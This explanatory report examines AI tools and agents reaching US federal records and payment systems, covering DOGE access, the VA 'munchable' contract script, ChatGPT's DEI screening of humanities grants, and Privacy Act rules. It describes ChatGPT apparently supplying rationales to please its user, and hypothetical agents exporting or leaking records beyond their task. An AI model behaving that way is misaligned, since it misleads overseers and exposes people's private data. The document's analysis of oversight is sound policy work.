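# Safeguards on AI access to sensitive government databases and payment systems

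## Federal records, federal payments and the AI tools that reach them

The United States government keeps records on almost everyone who lives in the country, and one Treasury bureau makes more than a billion payments a year on the government's behalf. Statutes, access approvals, outside audits and limits built into software together control who can see or change these records and who can send money. The designers of these safeguards had human users in mind, mainly clerks, contractors and officials. Federal agencies are now connecting AI tools to the same record and payment systems. An AI tool is any software built on an AI model, from a chatbot that reads text pasted in by an employee to an agent that logs in to other systems and acts there.

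Most of the detailed evidence on how well the safeguards work concerns people rather than AI agents. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and agencies soon gave its staff broad access to sensitive systems. Auditors, judges and congressional staff have since documented much of what followed. An AI agent with a login raises many of the same problems as a new employee with a login, but nobody can discipline an agent for breaking a promise to follow the rules. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", though he kept the existing legal definition of the technology.

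### What the databases hold

The Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits and issues the nine-digit numbers that identify people across American government and finance. Its master file of those numbers is the Numident. The Census Bureau's *BOC Census Numident (CNUM)* describes a processed version with one record for every Social Security number issued since 1936; the Numident itself also keeps every addition and correction made to a record. *Requests for Numident Records*, a page of the Social Security Administration's staff manual, lists the possible fields, including a person's full name at birth, other names used, date and place of birth, citizenship, race or ethnicity, sex, parents' names and date of death.

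The Social Security Administration also holds addresses, bank account numbers and medical records, according to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's Supreme Court dissent of June 2025, and school records and salary details, according to The Washington Times (2025). Other agencies keep their own large collections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)*, DOGE staff reportedly gained or sought access in early 2025 to the Social Security databases, the Treasury's payment records, the Internal Revenue Service's tax information and the federal employment records of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

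Linking such collections adds risk beyond what each one carries alone. A personnel file shows what a federal employee earns. If it is linked to tax and Social Security records through the Social Security number, one profile can also show the employee's other income, bank account, medical history and mother's name at birth (which many banks have used as a security question). A stolen password or a misdirected AI agent can then expose the whole profile instead of one agency's share. Removing names offers only limited protection. Researchers can still link the Census Bureau's version of the Numident to other datasets, even though it contains no names or Social Security numbers.

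Combining data from different systems also makes it less clear who is responsible for it. Jaikaran, Fiorentino and colleagues explain in *Access to Agency Data and Information Technology* (2025) that the officials in charge of a system decide who may use it, and that specific statutes place extra restrictions on tax and Social Security data. Copying the data into a new system puts different officials in charge of access, and they may know less about those restrictions.

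In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan wrote that several agencies had worked together to build a central database of citizens' private information, including Social Security numbers and citizenship status, despite protections Congress had enacted decades earlier to prevent exactly that kind of data bank. She also concluded that the agencies knew the database violated those protections.

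### How a federal payment travels

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service (the Fiscal Service) is the part of the Treasury that makes most federal payments. In fiscal year 2025 it made nearly 1.3 billion payments, worth over $6 trillion, for more than 250 federal entities, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). These were more than 88 percent of all federal payments that year. That is about three and a half million payments a day, far too many for its staff to examine one by one.

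Suppose the Department of Education owes a contractor $40,000. Department staff review and approve the bill. One employee then enters the payment in the Secure Payment System as part of a batch called a payment schedule. A second employee, the certifying officer, attests that the payment is legal, proper and correct. The certified schedule goes to the Payment Automation Manager, a system that validates the file, screens it for certain types of improper payment and sorts the payments into groups. The Fiscal Service submits the resulting files to the Federal Reserve, which pays the contractor, normally by electronic transfer. The Central Accounting Reporting System then picks up the payment information for the government's accounts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, described this process in *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026).

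Some federal payments go through other systems. Payments abroad go through one that the Fiscal Service operates with the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, and agencies with their own legal authority to pay can submit payment schedules directly to that system without using the Secure Payment System. Recipients of federal grants often withdraw the money themselves, through the Automated Standard Application for Payments, from an account the government has set up for them.

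On the main route, the paying agency decides whether the government owes the money, and the Fiscal Service pays on the agency's instruction. The damage a careless or hostile user can do therefore depends heavily on where along that route the user has access. Someone who can alter an amount in the Secure Payment System before the certifying officer signs might cause the government to pay the wrong amount. The same alteration in the Central Accounting Reporting System would falsify the books without sending any money.

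### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent consists of a model, a goal, credentials and tools. The model is a trained program that takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a database by itself. The goal is the task someone sets, such as listing last month's vendor payments that look like duplicates. The credentials are the password, key or digital token that other systems accept, and they carry whatever permissions the agency gave the account. The tools are software the agent uses to act, for example by running a database query, sending an email or filling in a form.

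These parts work in a loop. The model reads the goal and writes a request to use one of the tools. Ordinary software carries out the request under the agent's credentials and returns the result as text. The model reads the result, chooses the next step and continues until it judges the task complete. Because nobody scripts the steps beforehand, agents are useful for tasks that don't follow a fixed procedure, but someone reading an agent's instructions can't reliably predict everything it might try.

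The model determines what an agent tries to do, but the agent can only do what its credentials and tools allow. An agent looking for duplicate payments might decide to cancel them too, but the attempt will fail if its account is read-only. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards that federal agencies follow, also distinguishes agents from simpler AI tools. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a project still under way, NIST plans separate guidance for language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents working together.

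### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a glimpse of one record to control over a whole system. In rough order of consequence, the levels are:

1. Data pasted into a chatbot. The AI tool has no account in the government system and sees only what an employee copies across. The copied text has left the database's protection, however, and the database's own log shows nothing more than an employee looking something up. GAO found a human parallel at the Fiscal Service, where one DOGE team member had only "over the shoulder" access: staff opened payment systems on request and showed this person the data. Officials could not give GAO a full list of the systems involved, because this kind of viewing leaves no log tied to the viewer.

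2. Search over records. The agency connects an AI tool to a collection of files, and the tool fetches whatever matches a question. The employee no longer picks what the tool sees. A file that someone put in the collection by mistake can turn up in an answer.

3. A read-only account. The user can view everything the account covers, in any quantity. This level protects records from alteration and does much less to keep them secret. Another DOGE team member at the Treasury, whom GAO calls employee B, could not only view but also copy and print data from three payment systems.

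4. A read/write account. The user can create, change and delete data too. In the Secure Payment System that includes payment amounts, a power that employee B held for about a day through an administrator's mistake and did not use.

5. Source code, the instructions that make up the system's software. Anyone who reads it can learn how the system screens payments and so, perhaps, how to get past the screening. Anyone who can change it can alter the screening for every payment at once. (Permission only to read code arguably belongs lower on this list.)

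6. Administrator rights. An administrator can open accounts, change permissions and in many systems switch off the logs. Whistleblowers told staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that DOGE personnel had put a live copy of the Numident in a cloud environment and had administrator-level access to it, enough to manipulate, delete or export records, according to Biometric Update's *Senate report warns of DOGE's sweeping violations of privacy safeguards*. That account rests on the whistleblowers' word.

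7. Power to approve other users' access. The holder may never open a record and can still hand out any of the levels above. This power tends to come with a job and not with a login: Jaikaran and colleagues list department secretaries, system owners and program managers among the officials who may have it.

Because of the last level, a list of logins can be misleading. The DOGE team member who only looked over other people's shoulders also held, according to GAO, the delegated duties of the Fiscal Assistant Secretary, the Treasury official who oversees the Fiscal Service.

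One user can also have different levels of access to different systems. Employee B could see personal information in the Secure Payment System and the Payment Automation Manager, only non-personal data in the Central Accounting Reporting System, and only source code in the system for grant withdrawals. Saying that an AI agent "has access to Treasury payments" therefore conveys very little without naming the system and the level of access.

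The list applies to AI agents almost unchanged, since a payment system checks the account and its permissions, not whether a person or a program is using them. The main difference is speed. A person with a read-only account can also export a million records, but has to decide to do it, while an agent might do so as a routine step in answering a modest question.

### Executive Order 14158

DOGE's claim to access began with Executive Order 14158, which Trump signed on 20 January 2025. The Federal Register published the full text as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). Trump renamed an existing technology office, the United States Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service and placed it in the Executive Office of the President. He told every agency head to set up a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a team lead, an engineer,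 a human resources specialist and an attorney. He also told them to give the US DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and computer systems.

Agency heads were to follow the instruction "to the maximum extent consistent with law", and the DOGE Service had to adhere to "rigorous data protection standards". Trump also overrode earlier executive orders and regulations that might block the access, as far as a president can amend them directly. A president cannot amend a statute that way, so the Privacy Act and the laws on tax and Social Security data stayed in force. The order does not mention AI. It also does not specify levels of access, so an agency head reading it in January 2025 could not tell whether "full" meant permission to read everything, permission to change everything or something in between.

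A temporary organization within the DOGE Service ended on 4 July 2026, the date set in the order. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) notes that the wider DOGE Service and the agency teams could continue after that date. Under the order's terms, the closure does not cancel the access instruction.

The administration gave modernisation as its first reason. In the order, Trump called for better software, networks and IT systems across the government, and for agency systems that can exchange data. The second reason was to cut fraud and waste. In the litigation over Social Security records, DOGE argued that it needed the data to root out fraud and erroneous payments, The Washington Times reported. DOGE teams at the Departments of Education and Veterans Affairs reviewed contracts for savings. Treasury officials told GAO that the DOGE team there wanted to understand how money flows through the payment systems,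 find efficiencies, and help identify foreign aid payments that a separate order on such aid might affect.

The fraud argument is strong, but it conflicts with the worry about combined databases. A payment file alone does not show that a payee has died. Comparing it with the Numident, which contains dates of death, can expose payments to dead people, but this requires bringing the records together. Still, neither fraud detection nor modernisation clearly justifies the highest levels of access. An analyst or AI agent with permission to read the records can find a suspicious payment and refer it to the agency that certified it. Modernising a system eventually requires changing its code, but engineers can do much of that work on a test copy with invented records.

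### The safeguards a request meets

If an agency wants an AI agent to compare benefit payments with death records, its lawyers must first establish whether the Privacy Act of 1974, and any statute covering the particular data, permits the comparison. A court may halt the project before it starts or partway through if someone sues. The officials responsible for each system then approve or refuse an account. For a human user, they would also check for a background check, training and a signed copy of the security rules. The account's limits then determine which records the agent can read, whether it can write, and what tools it can use.

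If the work leads to a payment, a certifying officer has to certify the payment. Audit logs record what the agent's account does throughout, and data loss prevention software scans for sensitive data leaving the network. Before the agency cuts off anyone's benefit, a person may have to review the agent's output under the White House budget office's rules for high-impact AI. Those rules cover AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Outside auditors come last, sometimes long afterward. GAO published its report on Employee B's access almost fifteen months after the employee resigned from the Treasury on 6 February 2025.

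## How AI tools entered federal agencies during the 2025 and 2026 restructuring

Accounts of DOGE and AI often conflate three situations. In some cases, a person gets a login and looks through records. In others, someone copies data out of a system and runs an AI tool on the copy. In a few, at least as officials describe their plans, an AI agent gets its own credentials and works in the live system. To prevent harm, an agency has to know which situation it faces. For example, refusing an account to a person or an AI agent does not protect data that a colleague has already exported.

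The evidence is strongest for people with broad access. Three cases in which AI analyzed copied data are known in some detail, and in one of them the people who used the tool testified under oath. There is much less evidence of AI agents with their own access to sensitive federal records.

### People with broad access

GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026) identifies 206 DOGE personnel who held positions in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026. GAO left out team members who worked only for an agency, and ten of the 25 agencies it asked had not supplied the information by late July 2026. The count does not separate out those who could open a sensitive database.

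A single person can create the risk of combined profiles without any AI. OPB (2025) reported in March that fewer than 50 people had access to the Social Security Administration's databases, and that only one of them, DOGE employee Akash Bobba, could also access the government's personnel and student loan files.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and has about 76,000 contracts with private companies. In late February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. DOGE sent the VA a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, who had no experience of government or health care. ProPublica (2025) reported that he started on 17 March and finished the first version of a script to review contracts the next day, using AI to help write the code. He spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing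 them.

The script ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice, first to extract basic facts such as the contract number and total value, and then to classify whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in a federal contract are mostly summary information. Newer OpenAI models could take more than fifty times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract.

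In his prompt, he told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints an excerpt in which he made an explicit exception for medical records systems and for health IT that directly supported care. He did not tell the model how the VA operates or which contracts federal law requires. He told it to flag contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) but did not define the term.

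The model flagged contracts for internet service on the grounds that connectivity was several steps removed from clinical care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely, even though it had found none of the facts it was supposed to extract. A more careful design would have sent contracts with missing information to a person. ProPublica found that Lavingia's only corrections to the prompt after earlier errors were meant to catch contracts the model had failed to flag.

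The model made larger errors on contract values. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or roughly $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It had picked up irrelevant numbers or read outdated versions of the documents. Lavingia could have taken the correct values from USASpending, a public database, without using a language model.

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, but it is unknown how many of them the VA cancelled as a result. ProPublica reported that by June 2025 the department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall, and that Democratic staff of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee counted 655. Its reporters matched at least two dozen cancelled contracts to DOGE's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

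VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent" and said that career experts, contracting officials and senior leaders reviewed every decision. Lavingia agreed that nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and said VA staff had corrected the wrong values. The totals give some support to the claim of human review, because even if every cancelled contract had come from his list, the VA would have kept about two-thirds of the flagged ones at that point. But the totals don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the cancelled contracts. VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, some had to defend a contract in 255 characters.

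Some of the VA's ordinary IT controls still worked. In a passage quoted in *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary*, Lavingia complained that security policies stopped him from installing standard programming tools on his government laptop. He also never got approval to put anything into live use, according to *Founder Sahil Lavingia says he was booted from DOGE*. But these controls protected the VA's live systems, and the contract script only had to read copies and produce a list. An AI agent that cancelled contracts in the procurement system would have needed the approval Lavingia never got.

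In late March he published the script online, with Elon Musk's permission. Contractors then wrote to ask how to keep their contracts. Publishing the script made it easier to criticise, but also showed contractors which phrases, if included in the first few pages, might protect them.

### The Education Department's data

The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that DOGE staff had fed sensitive Education Department data into AI software. The story also ran in the Daily Herald as *Elon Musk’s DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI*. Two anonymous people with knowledge of the work said the data included internal financial records and personal information about people who manage grants. The DOGE team accessed the software through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and used it to examine the department's spending, including contracts, grants, and work trips. One of the sources said agency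 leaders had directed lower-level staff to give the team access.

The work helped DOGE target dozens of contracts for cuts. The Post could not establish which AI model the team used, and its story doesn't describe any check on the output. A department spokeswoman, Madi Biedermann, said the DOGE representatives were federal employees with the necessary clearances and that nothing inappropriate was happening.

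Where the software ran matters a good deal. EPIC's *DOGE’s grab of personal data stokes privacy and security fears* (2025) reports that several lawyers opposing DOGE accepted that feeding records to an AI program might be lawful if the program was in-house and closely guarded. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group, said this would still raise the chances of inappropriate access. The phrase "through Azure" doesn't establish whether the program was in-house, because an agency can run a closed system on Azure and a user can also reach outside companies' models there.

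On 18 February the department told senators that all borrower data remained inside its network and was "not being fed through any Artificial Intelligence system". This did not contradict the Post's story, whose anonymous sources had described data on grant managers and spending rather than borrowers. Elizabeth Warren and more than a dozen other members of the U.S. Senate (2025) pointed out that the department had given no such assurance about two other systems, one of which held financial data on its loan and grant programs. One employee had had read-only access to both systems, which the department had since revoked without explaining why.

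The Post's story also shows how easy it is to confuse different kinds of access. DOGE staff used past training records to put about 100 employees on leave, most of whom had signed up for a single diversity course. Nobody quoted in the story said that AI picked them, and a person with a spreadsheet could have done it. The harm came from access to personnel data, so a ban on AI would not have prevented it.

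### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The best-documented case involves much less sensitive data. In April 2025, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, archives and public history. Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

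Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had rated grants by how closely they related to DEI and other subjects that Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then looked for more grants to cut among those the staff had marked as not applicable. He pasted short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. The American Council of Learned Societies, which sued over the cuts, says he pasted in 1,162 descriptions. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

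ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitise books with movable paper flaps from a medical library, because the work would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". The question made such answers likely, because almost anything in the humanities relates "at all" to some group of people and 120 characters left no room to express doubt.

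Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, should have checked the result. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he saw that some made no sense, and on 1 April he asked Fox to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request, and McDonald had no power to stop the cancellations. DOGE then sent the termination notices from an address outside NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

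It is unclear how much ChatGPT changed the outcome. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so almost any selection method would have produced a similar list. ChatGPT may have mattered more as a source of reasons for the cancellations. McMahon wrote that it might have supplied rationales simply to satisfy what the user seemed to want.

The government's first court record of the decision contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. Government lawyers produced some 3,700 more, including the ChatGPT material, only after McMahon ordered a fuller search. In her final ruling, on 7 May 2026, she blocked the terminations as unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). Government lawyers had argued that ChatGPT, not officials, had chosen which grants to cut. She answered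 that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

Her reasoning seems to apply equally to an AI agent, since an agency chooses that tool too. But the evidence might be harder to recover. Fox's prompts and ChatGPT's answers survived because he kept them in a spreadsheet. An agent that reads and classifies a file leaves a comparable record only if someone has set it up to do so.

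### Chatbots for ordinary staff

Separately from DOGE's reviews, agencies were giving chatbots to their own employees. The General Services Administration, which handles buildings and purchasing for the rest of the government, introduced one called GSAi in March 2025. In August 2025 it opened USAi, a platform where other agencies can try models from several companies. These chatbots normally have the lowest level of access, although an employee can paste very sensitive information into them.

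Clinical staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) have two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The department's inspector general studied their use between October 2025 and February 2026 and found that the VA had provided them without proper oversight, creating risks for patient safety, FedScoop reported. A third tool, a pilot that drafts clinical notes, seemed to have more governance. In an earlier memo, the inspector general had warned that the VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, according to FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. The chatbots can't change a patient's record themselves, but a clinician can copy a wrong answer into it.

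### How far agencies have moved to AI agents

The federal AI use-case inventory is the closest thing to an official count of AI use in federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, compiles it each year from agencies' reports. A use case is a particular application of AI, such as sorting incoming claims. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 use cases at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), so about half were still plans or had ended.

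Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a similar total but counts 41 agencies and growth of only 69 percent. The growth rates differ mainly because Brookings starts from a higher 2024 figure, roughly 2,130. Both rates overstate the spread of AI, since some of the increase probably reflects clearer instructions on what to report. NASA alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the rise in OMB's figures. Its count went from about 18 use cases to 425, based on the percentage increase that FedScoop reported.

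None of these totals separates AI agents from other AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes questions for agencies about the type of AI, whether personal information is involved and whether the system has a security authorisation. OMB did not ask whether the tool has its own account, or whether that account can change data as well as read it. An agency could give the same answers to most of the questions about an agent that can edit benefit records as about a program that only summarises them.

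The inventory has other gaps. OMB exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it let other agencies report twenty common uses collectively. These uses include searching agency information with a retrieval system, so a tool that can reach many files may appear only as a ticked box. According to Brookings, the inventory also does not account for AI deployed through DOGE. It therefore leaves out the most controversial cases of AI entering the government in 2025.

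Agencies classified 445 of the 2025 use cases as high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk-control information that OMB required. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether an agency skipped the tests or only failed to report them.

Agencies submitted these reports by December 2025, so the best evidence for late 2026 is what officials have said. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that cuts to staff and contractors had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back afterwards. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas made this conditional on agents having minimal privileges and running without a person only on networks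 that the agency has analysed and continuously monitors.

Other officials at the same event were at different stages. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep humans in the loop. An official at the National Institutes of Health said that in a year his institute had moved from using AI for personal productivity to "purpose-built applications", which may or may not include agents. The State Department's representative talked mainly about a chatbot.

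These statements suggest that at least some federal IT managers now consider agents a practical option. They don't show how many agents have live access to tax, benefit or payment records. Rojas was describing how he thought agents should work, and Will's report does not mention any agent at Rojas's department that already handles such records.

### The case for speed and the case against

Supporters of faster AI adoption can point to real problems. GAO estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. The VA receives more than two million disability claims a year, and the average decision takes 130 days, according to a March 2025 email from a senior VA official that ProPublica obtained. A small pilot had cut the time to under 30 days for 3 percent of recent claims. The official hoped that AI, other automation and changes in work practices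 could raise that share to 30 percent or more.

Old systems and slow procurement add to the delay, and delay harms people too. A veteran who waits four months for a disability payment may be unable to pay rent. Lavingia's experience supports part of this argument, because the VA's restrictions left him with an outdated model, which probably made his tool worse. Even critics of DOGE's methods have accepted that AI has a place in government. *Using AI to Improve the Government* (Frazier, 2025) argued that AI could transform the federal government if used properly, but that improper use would violate the Privacy Act.

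The documented failures also had causes other than old technology. Lavingia had two days and Fox used a one-line question, and neither gave the model the information a competent human reviewer would have wanted. A newer model might have read the whole contract or caught the absurd dollar values, but it still couldn't have determined which services the VA was legally required to buy unless someone had supplied that information or a way to look it up.

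Speed is also much easier to justify for some tasks than for others. If an AI tool helps to approve a straightforward disability claim in a week, the veteran benefits and the agency can audit a sample later. A hasty contract or grant cancellation is harder to undo. In April 2025, Fox reported that DOGE had delivered 1,208 termination notices in one night. McMahon paused the terminations later that year but did not issue her final ruling until May 2026.

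Canceling a contract quickly can also save less than it appears to. In an audit of contract terminations at the Department of Homeland Security, which did not involve AI, GAO examined one contract that had already been allocated nearly $167 million. The department spent more than $48 million on ongoing work after partly terminating the contract, FedScoop (2026) reported.

Staff cuts make the trade-off worse. The VA defended the contract tool mainly by saying that its employees checked the results. At the time, Trump officials were aiming to cut around 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 workers. At the Department of Agriculture, Rojas gave such cuts as the reason to let AI agents work without a person watching. An agency that adopts AI because it has too few people to do the work may also have too few to check what the AI has done.

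## What the Privacy Act and related laws permit and forbid

Before an agency can use an AI agent on its records, it has to establish that the agent may legally read them. The main statute is the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate and a series of scandals over illegal surveillance of political opponents. Computers that could fill several rooms were already in use, but *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) argues that Congress designed the law mainly for paper files. The Act does not mention AI, so lawyers have to apply wording meant for clerks to AI agents.

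### The ban on disclosure and its exceptions

The Privacy Act (5 U.S.C. § 552a) applies to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, Social Security number or other identifier. It protects citizens and lawful permanent residents. An agency may not disclose a record from such a system to any person or to another agency unless the individual has requested or agreed to the disclosure in writing. The Act lists thirteen exceptions, most of which cover a particular recipient, such as the Census Bureau, GAO or a court that has ordered the disclosure.

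The most important exception within an agency is need to know, which lets the agency show a record to its own officers and employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". The person must work for the agency that maintains the record and must need that record for their duties. A central dispute in the DOGE lawsuits was how strictly to read these two conditions.

The usual exception for sharing records outside the agency is routine use. It covers uses compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record, regardless of how often the sharing happens. The agency must announce the use publicly at least 30 days beforehand and invite comments. But agencies write their own routine uses, and "compatible" can be read broadly. Experts on a panel convened for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that agencies could rely on broadly worded routine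 uses to feed far more personal data into AI than Congress intended.

The announcement appears in a system of records notice in the Federal Register. It must list the kinds of people and records in the system, each routine use, the agency's policies on storage and access, and the official responsible. The agency must also notify Congress and OMB before it creates a system of records or significantly changes one.

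Several other duties apply even if nobody outside the agency sees a record. An agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or executive order. Records it uses to make a decision about someone must be accurate and complete enough to be fair to that person. The agency must also maintain "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" against foreseeable threats. The accuracy duty would apply if an AI tool garbled a veteran's medical history and the VA used the garbled record to deny a claim. It would not have covered the VA contract tool's imaginary $34 million values, because those records described contracts, not individuals.

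Finally, the agency must keep an accounting of its disclosures that records the date, nature and purpose of each one and the recipient's name and address. It must retain this for at least five years and usually has to show it to the individual on request. But Congress exempted disclosures to the agency's own staff under the need-to-know exception. An employee with an authorized account, or an AI agent working for one, can therefore read a million files without creating an entry that the people in them could ask to see. Security rules may require an audit log, but the Act's accounting provision gives individuals no right to read it.

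### What a victim or prosecutor has to prove

Someone who sues over an unlawful disclosure has to show that the agency violated the Act, that the violation had an adverse effect on them, and that it was "intentional or willful". A plaintiff who succeeds can recover actual damages of at least $1,000, plus costs and legal fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that actual damages means provable financial loss, so plaintiffs cannot recover damages for fear or humiliation after a leak. In most cases the plaintiff has two years to sue.

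The Act's remedies are also narrow. A court can order an agency to correct a record or to give people their own files, but for an unlawful disclosure it can award only money damages. Anyone who wants a court to stop the access must rely on another law.

The criminal provisions require more proof, and the maximum penalty for each offence is a $5,000 fine, with no prison term. An officer or employee commits a misdemeanour by willfully disclosing a record that they know the law prohibits disclosing, or by willfully running a system of records without publishing the required notice. Anyone who knowingly and willfully obtains a record under false pretences also commits a misdemeanour.

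These penalties are poorly suited to AI agents. Nobody can prosecute an agent, and the employee who gave it a loosely worded task probably didn't know that it would email a spreadsheet to the wrong address. The civil claim may fit somewhat better, because it depends on the agency's conduct. An agency that deployed an agent after its own testers had reported leaks would have trouble arguing that the next leak was an accident. But the victim would still need to prove a financial loss.

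### Fitting an AI agent into the text

If an AI agent at the Treasury pulls a person's record from a Social Security system, the wording of the Privacy Act makes clear that the Social Security Administration has disclosed the record to another agency. The disclosure requires the person's consent or an exception, just as it would if a Treasury clerk had asked for the file by telephone.

The Act is harder to apply to an AI agent's queries within a single agency. It bans disclosure "to any person" but does not define "person", and software running on the agency's own servers does not obviously qualify. Disclosure could occur only when an employee sees the output, or as soon as the agency gives records to a system that may copy, summarise or act on them. The question is unsettled, but it matters less in practice than it seems. The Act defines "maintain" to include "use", so the duties on accuracy,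 relevance and security apply from the agent's first query under either reading.

The need-to-know exception covers officers and employees, and an AI agent is neither, so the need must belong to a human, presumably the employee who set the task. If an agent runs every night on a schedule and no particular person reads the results, the agency may have trouble identifying that employee.

How far that person's need extends is debatable. Suppose an employee has to find out whether the agency paid one retiree twice, and the agent opens ten thousand other retirees' files to do so. The agency could argue that this no more discloses those files than ordinary database software does when it scans thousands of rows to find one. That argument works if the agent returns a single answer and keeps nothing else, but it is much weaker if the agent copies the other files into working notes that colleagues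 can read. An agency can avoid much of this dispute by limiting the agent's account to the records the task requires.

When an agency sends records to a model on a company's servers, the most natural reading is that it has disclosed them to the company. If an agency hires a contractor to operate a system of records "to accomplish an agency function", the contractor clause in the U.S. Code obliges the agency to apply the Act's requirements to that system. The clause seems to clearly cover a company that stores benefit files and runs an agent that looks people up by name. It arguably does not cover a company whose model processes a passage of text and then deletes it, because that company never operates anything from which people retrieve records by name. That argument is weaker if the company keeps searchable transcripts.

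The clause expressly treats the contractor's staff as agency employees only for the criminal penalties, and doesn't clearly make them employees for the need-to-know exception. A cautious agency would publish a routine use that covers the vendor, or run the model on its own machines so that no company receives the records.

AI tools can change whether the Act applies. Whether records form a "system of records" depends on how the agency retrieves them. A folder of scanned letters that staff search only by topic may fall outside the Act, however sensitive the letters are. If an AI agent starts retrieving them by the writer's name, the agency may have created a system of records without publishing the required notice. One stray search probably isn't enough, but a regular practice could be. This would be a crime only if an official willfully kept the system going without the notice.

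### Computer matching, step by step

Congress added rules on computer matching to the Privacy Act in 1988. They apply when agencies use computers to compare two or more systems of records, or one system with state or local records, to check who is eligible for a federal benefit or to recover money. They also apply to comparisons of federal personnel and payroll records. The rules cover these matches whether a conventional script or an AI agent performs them.

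In the ordinary case, the agencies go through these steps:

1. They sign a written agreement. It states the purpose and legal authority, the expected savings, every data element they will compare, the approximate number of records, and the start and end dates. It also covers security, the destruction of records afterwards and what anyone knows about the records' accuracy, and it limits copying. GAO may inspect the records to check compliance.

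2. A Data Integrity Board at each agency reviews the agreement. The board consists of senior officials and includes the inspector general, who may not chair it. It normally needs a cost-benefit analysis showing that the match is likely to pay for itself. If the board refuses, a party to the agreement can appeal to the director of OMB, who may overrule it on stated conditions.

3. The agencies send the agreement to two congressional committees and wait 30 days. The agreement lasts at most 18 months, and the board may extend it for one more year without further review if nothing has changed. Matches with state or local governments also need a notice in the Federal Register.

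4. After the comparison, the agency independently verifies any match it wants to act on. The statute describes this as "investigation and confirmation of specific information", such as whether the person actually had the income that the computer found.

5. The agency tells the individual what it found and how to contest it. It then waits for the period that the benefit program's rules set, or for 30 days if they set none. Only then may it suspend, reduce or end the benefit.

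The last two steps have exceptions. A board can excuse independent verification if the information consists only of the identification and amount of benefits the other agency paid, and the board is highly confident in that information. An agency can also act before the notice period ends if waiting might threaten public health or safety.

An agency that supplies records for a match, such as the Social Security Administration, must stop supplying them if it has reason to believe that the receiving agency is cutting off people's benefits without verification or notice.

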